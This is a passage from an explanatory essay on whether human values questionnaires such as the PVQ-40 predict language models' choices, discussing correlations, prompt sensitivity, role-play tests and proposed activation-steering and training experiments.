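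The correlation between a value's PVQ-40 score and how often respondents chose actions associated with that value was 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. Each correlation is based on only ten values, so its margin of error is wide enough to include both zero and a strong correlation. The difference between the two figures is therefore not evidence that models and people differ.

Patterns of choices correlated at 0.99 or more between any two models, and at 0.99 between the models and the average person. Training may have made the models' values uniform, or some options may just be better advice. In one example, a mother is upset that her former partner wants their son to meet his new girlfriend. The options include insisting on being consulted in future and proposing a meeting to revisit their agreement. Most sensible respondents would pick the meeting, whatever they value most. If the options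 written to represent power are often unattractive, every model will seem to reject power.

Huang and colleagues also checked the effect of their prompts, with mixed implications:

- Across five wordings, the questionnaire scores varied by 9.3 per cent of their average and the choices by 2.5 per cent. Two of the questionnaire prompts named Schwartz, which makes the purpose of the test easy to recognise.
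- The Chinese and English versions of the questionnaire gave nearly the same profiles, with correlations of at least 0.95 for every model. The researchers did not translate the choices, so this check covers only half of the comparison.
- Changing the temperature made no significant difference to the choices of the four models they tested.

In a second experiment, four models picked the action that matched a named value 89 per cent of the time. When the researchers told them to act as someone who strongly holds that value, accuracy fell by up to 6.6 percentage points. Huang and colleagues call this resistance to role-play, but a believable performance would also produce a small drop, because someone who cares deeply about achievement may still sometimes choose the kind option.

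### The defence that people are inconsistent too

People don't always act on the values they report, so it may be unfair to expect more of a language model. In 2003, Anat Bardi and Shalom Schwartz found that people's scores for tradition and stimulation were closely related to how often they acted on those values, but the relation was weak for benevolence and security. A modest correlation between a model's reported values and its behavior therefore doesn't prove that it lacks a disposition.

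The 0.41 figure in *Knowing But Not Doing* supports this defence less than it seems to. The paper describes it as a comparison between the group's average questionnaire scores and its average choices. Suppose people who value security highly choose secure options twice as often as others do, but those options are unattractive and rarely chosen overall. The questionnaire would then predict individuals' choices well, even though the averages did not match. Testing the defence would require comparing each individual's questionnaire scores with their choices.

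*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* compared individuals. The people who rated the prewritten replies had also filled in questionnaires on values and personality, and they judged replies that matched their profiles to be closer to their own thinking. The effect also held for people whose data the researchers had not used to link replies to values. This is good evidence that the replies and the questionnaires reflect something in common in people. It isn't quite evidence about behaviour, because the ratings are also self-reports.

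The defence is also inadequate, because if questionnaires predict behaviour poorly in models as well as in people, a factor found in a model's answers is weak evidence of how the model will act.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

| Test | Result | What it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Describe concrete situations instead of naming values | the factor disappears in models but not in people | the meaning of the questions |
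| Strengthen one value's direction in the activations | answers about neighbouring and opposite values shift as the circle predicts | an internal arrangement that the model uses |
| Compare factor scores with choices in tasks that mention no values | higher scorers choose accordingly | a disposition to act |

Each test needs a control. Strengthening a random direction by the same amount shows how much disruption alone changes the answers. The behavioural tasks need options of similar quality, or everyone will choose the same one and the factor will have no differences to predict. They also need respondents who differ, and these should be the same personas or models that the factor came from. A measure of response style would show whether the factor predicts anything beyond a habit of agreeing.

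Changing a model's dispositions through training would provide even more convincing evidence. If the same disposition produces both a model's answers and its behaviour, training that changes the answers should change the behaviour in the same direction. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* reports early evidence from four pairs of models, each pair being a model before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Scores for considerate values and traits rose in 11 of 12 comparisons on the questionnaires but in only seven on the probable replies. The replies changed in similar ways in all four pairs, with an average similarity of 0.78 on a scale from −1 to 1. But within each pair, the changes in values in the replies did not match those on the PVQ-40, with an average similarity of −0.10. Four pairs is a small sample, but the result is hard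 to reconcile with a single disposition producing both.
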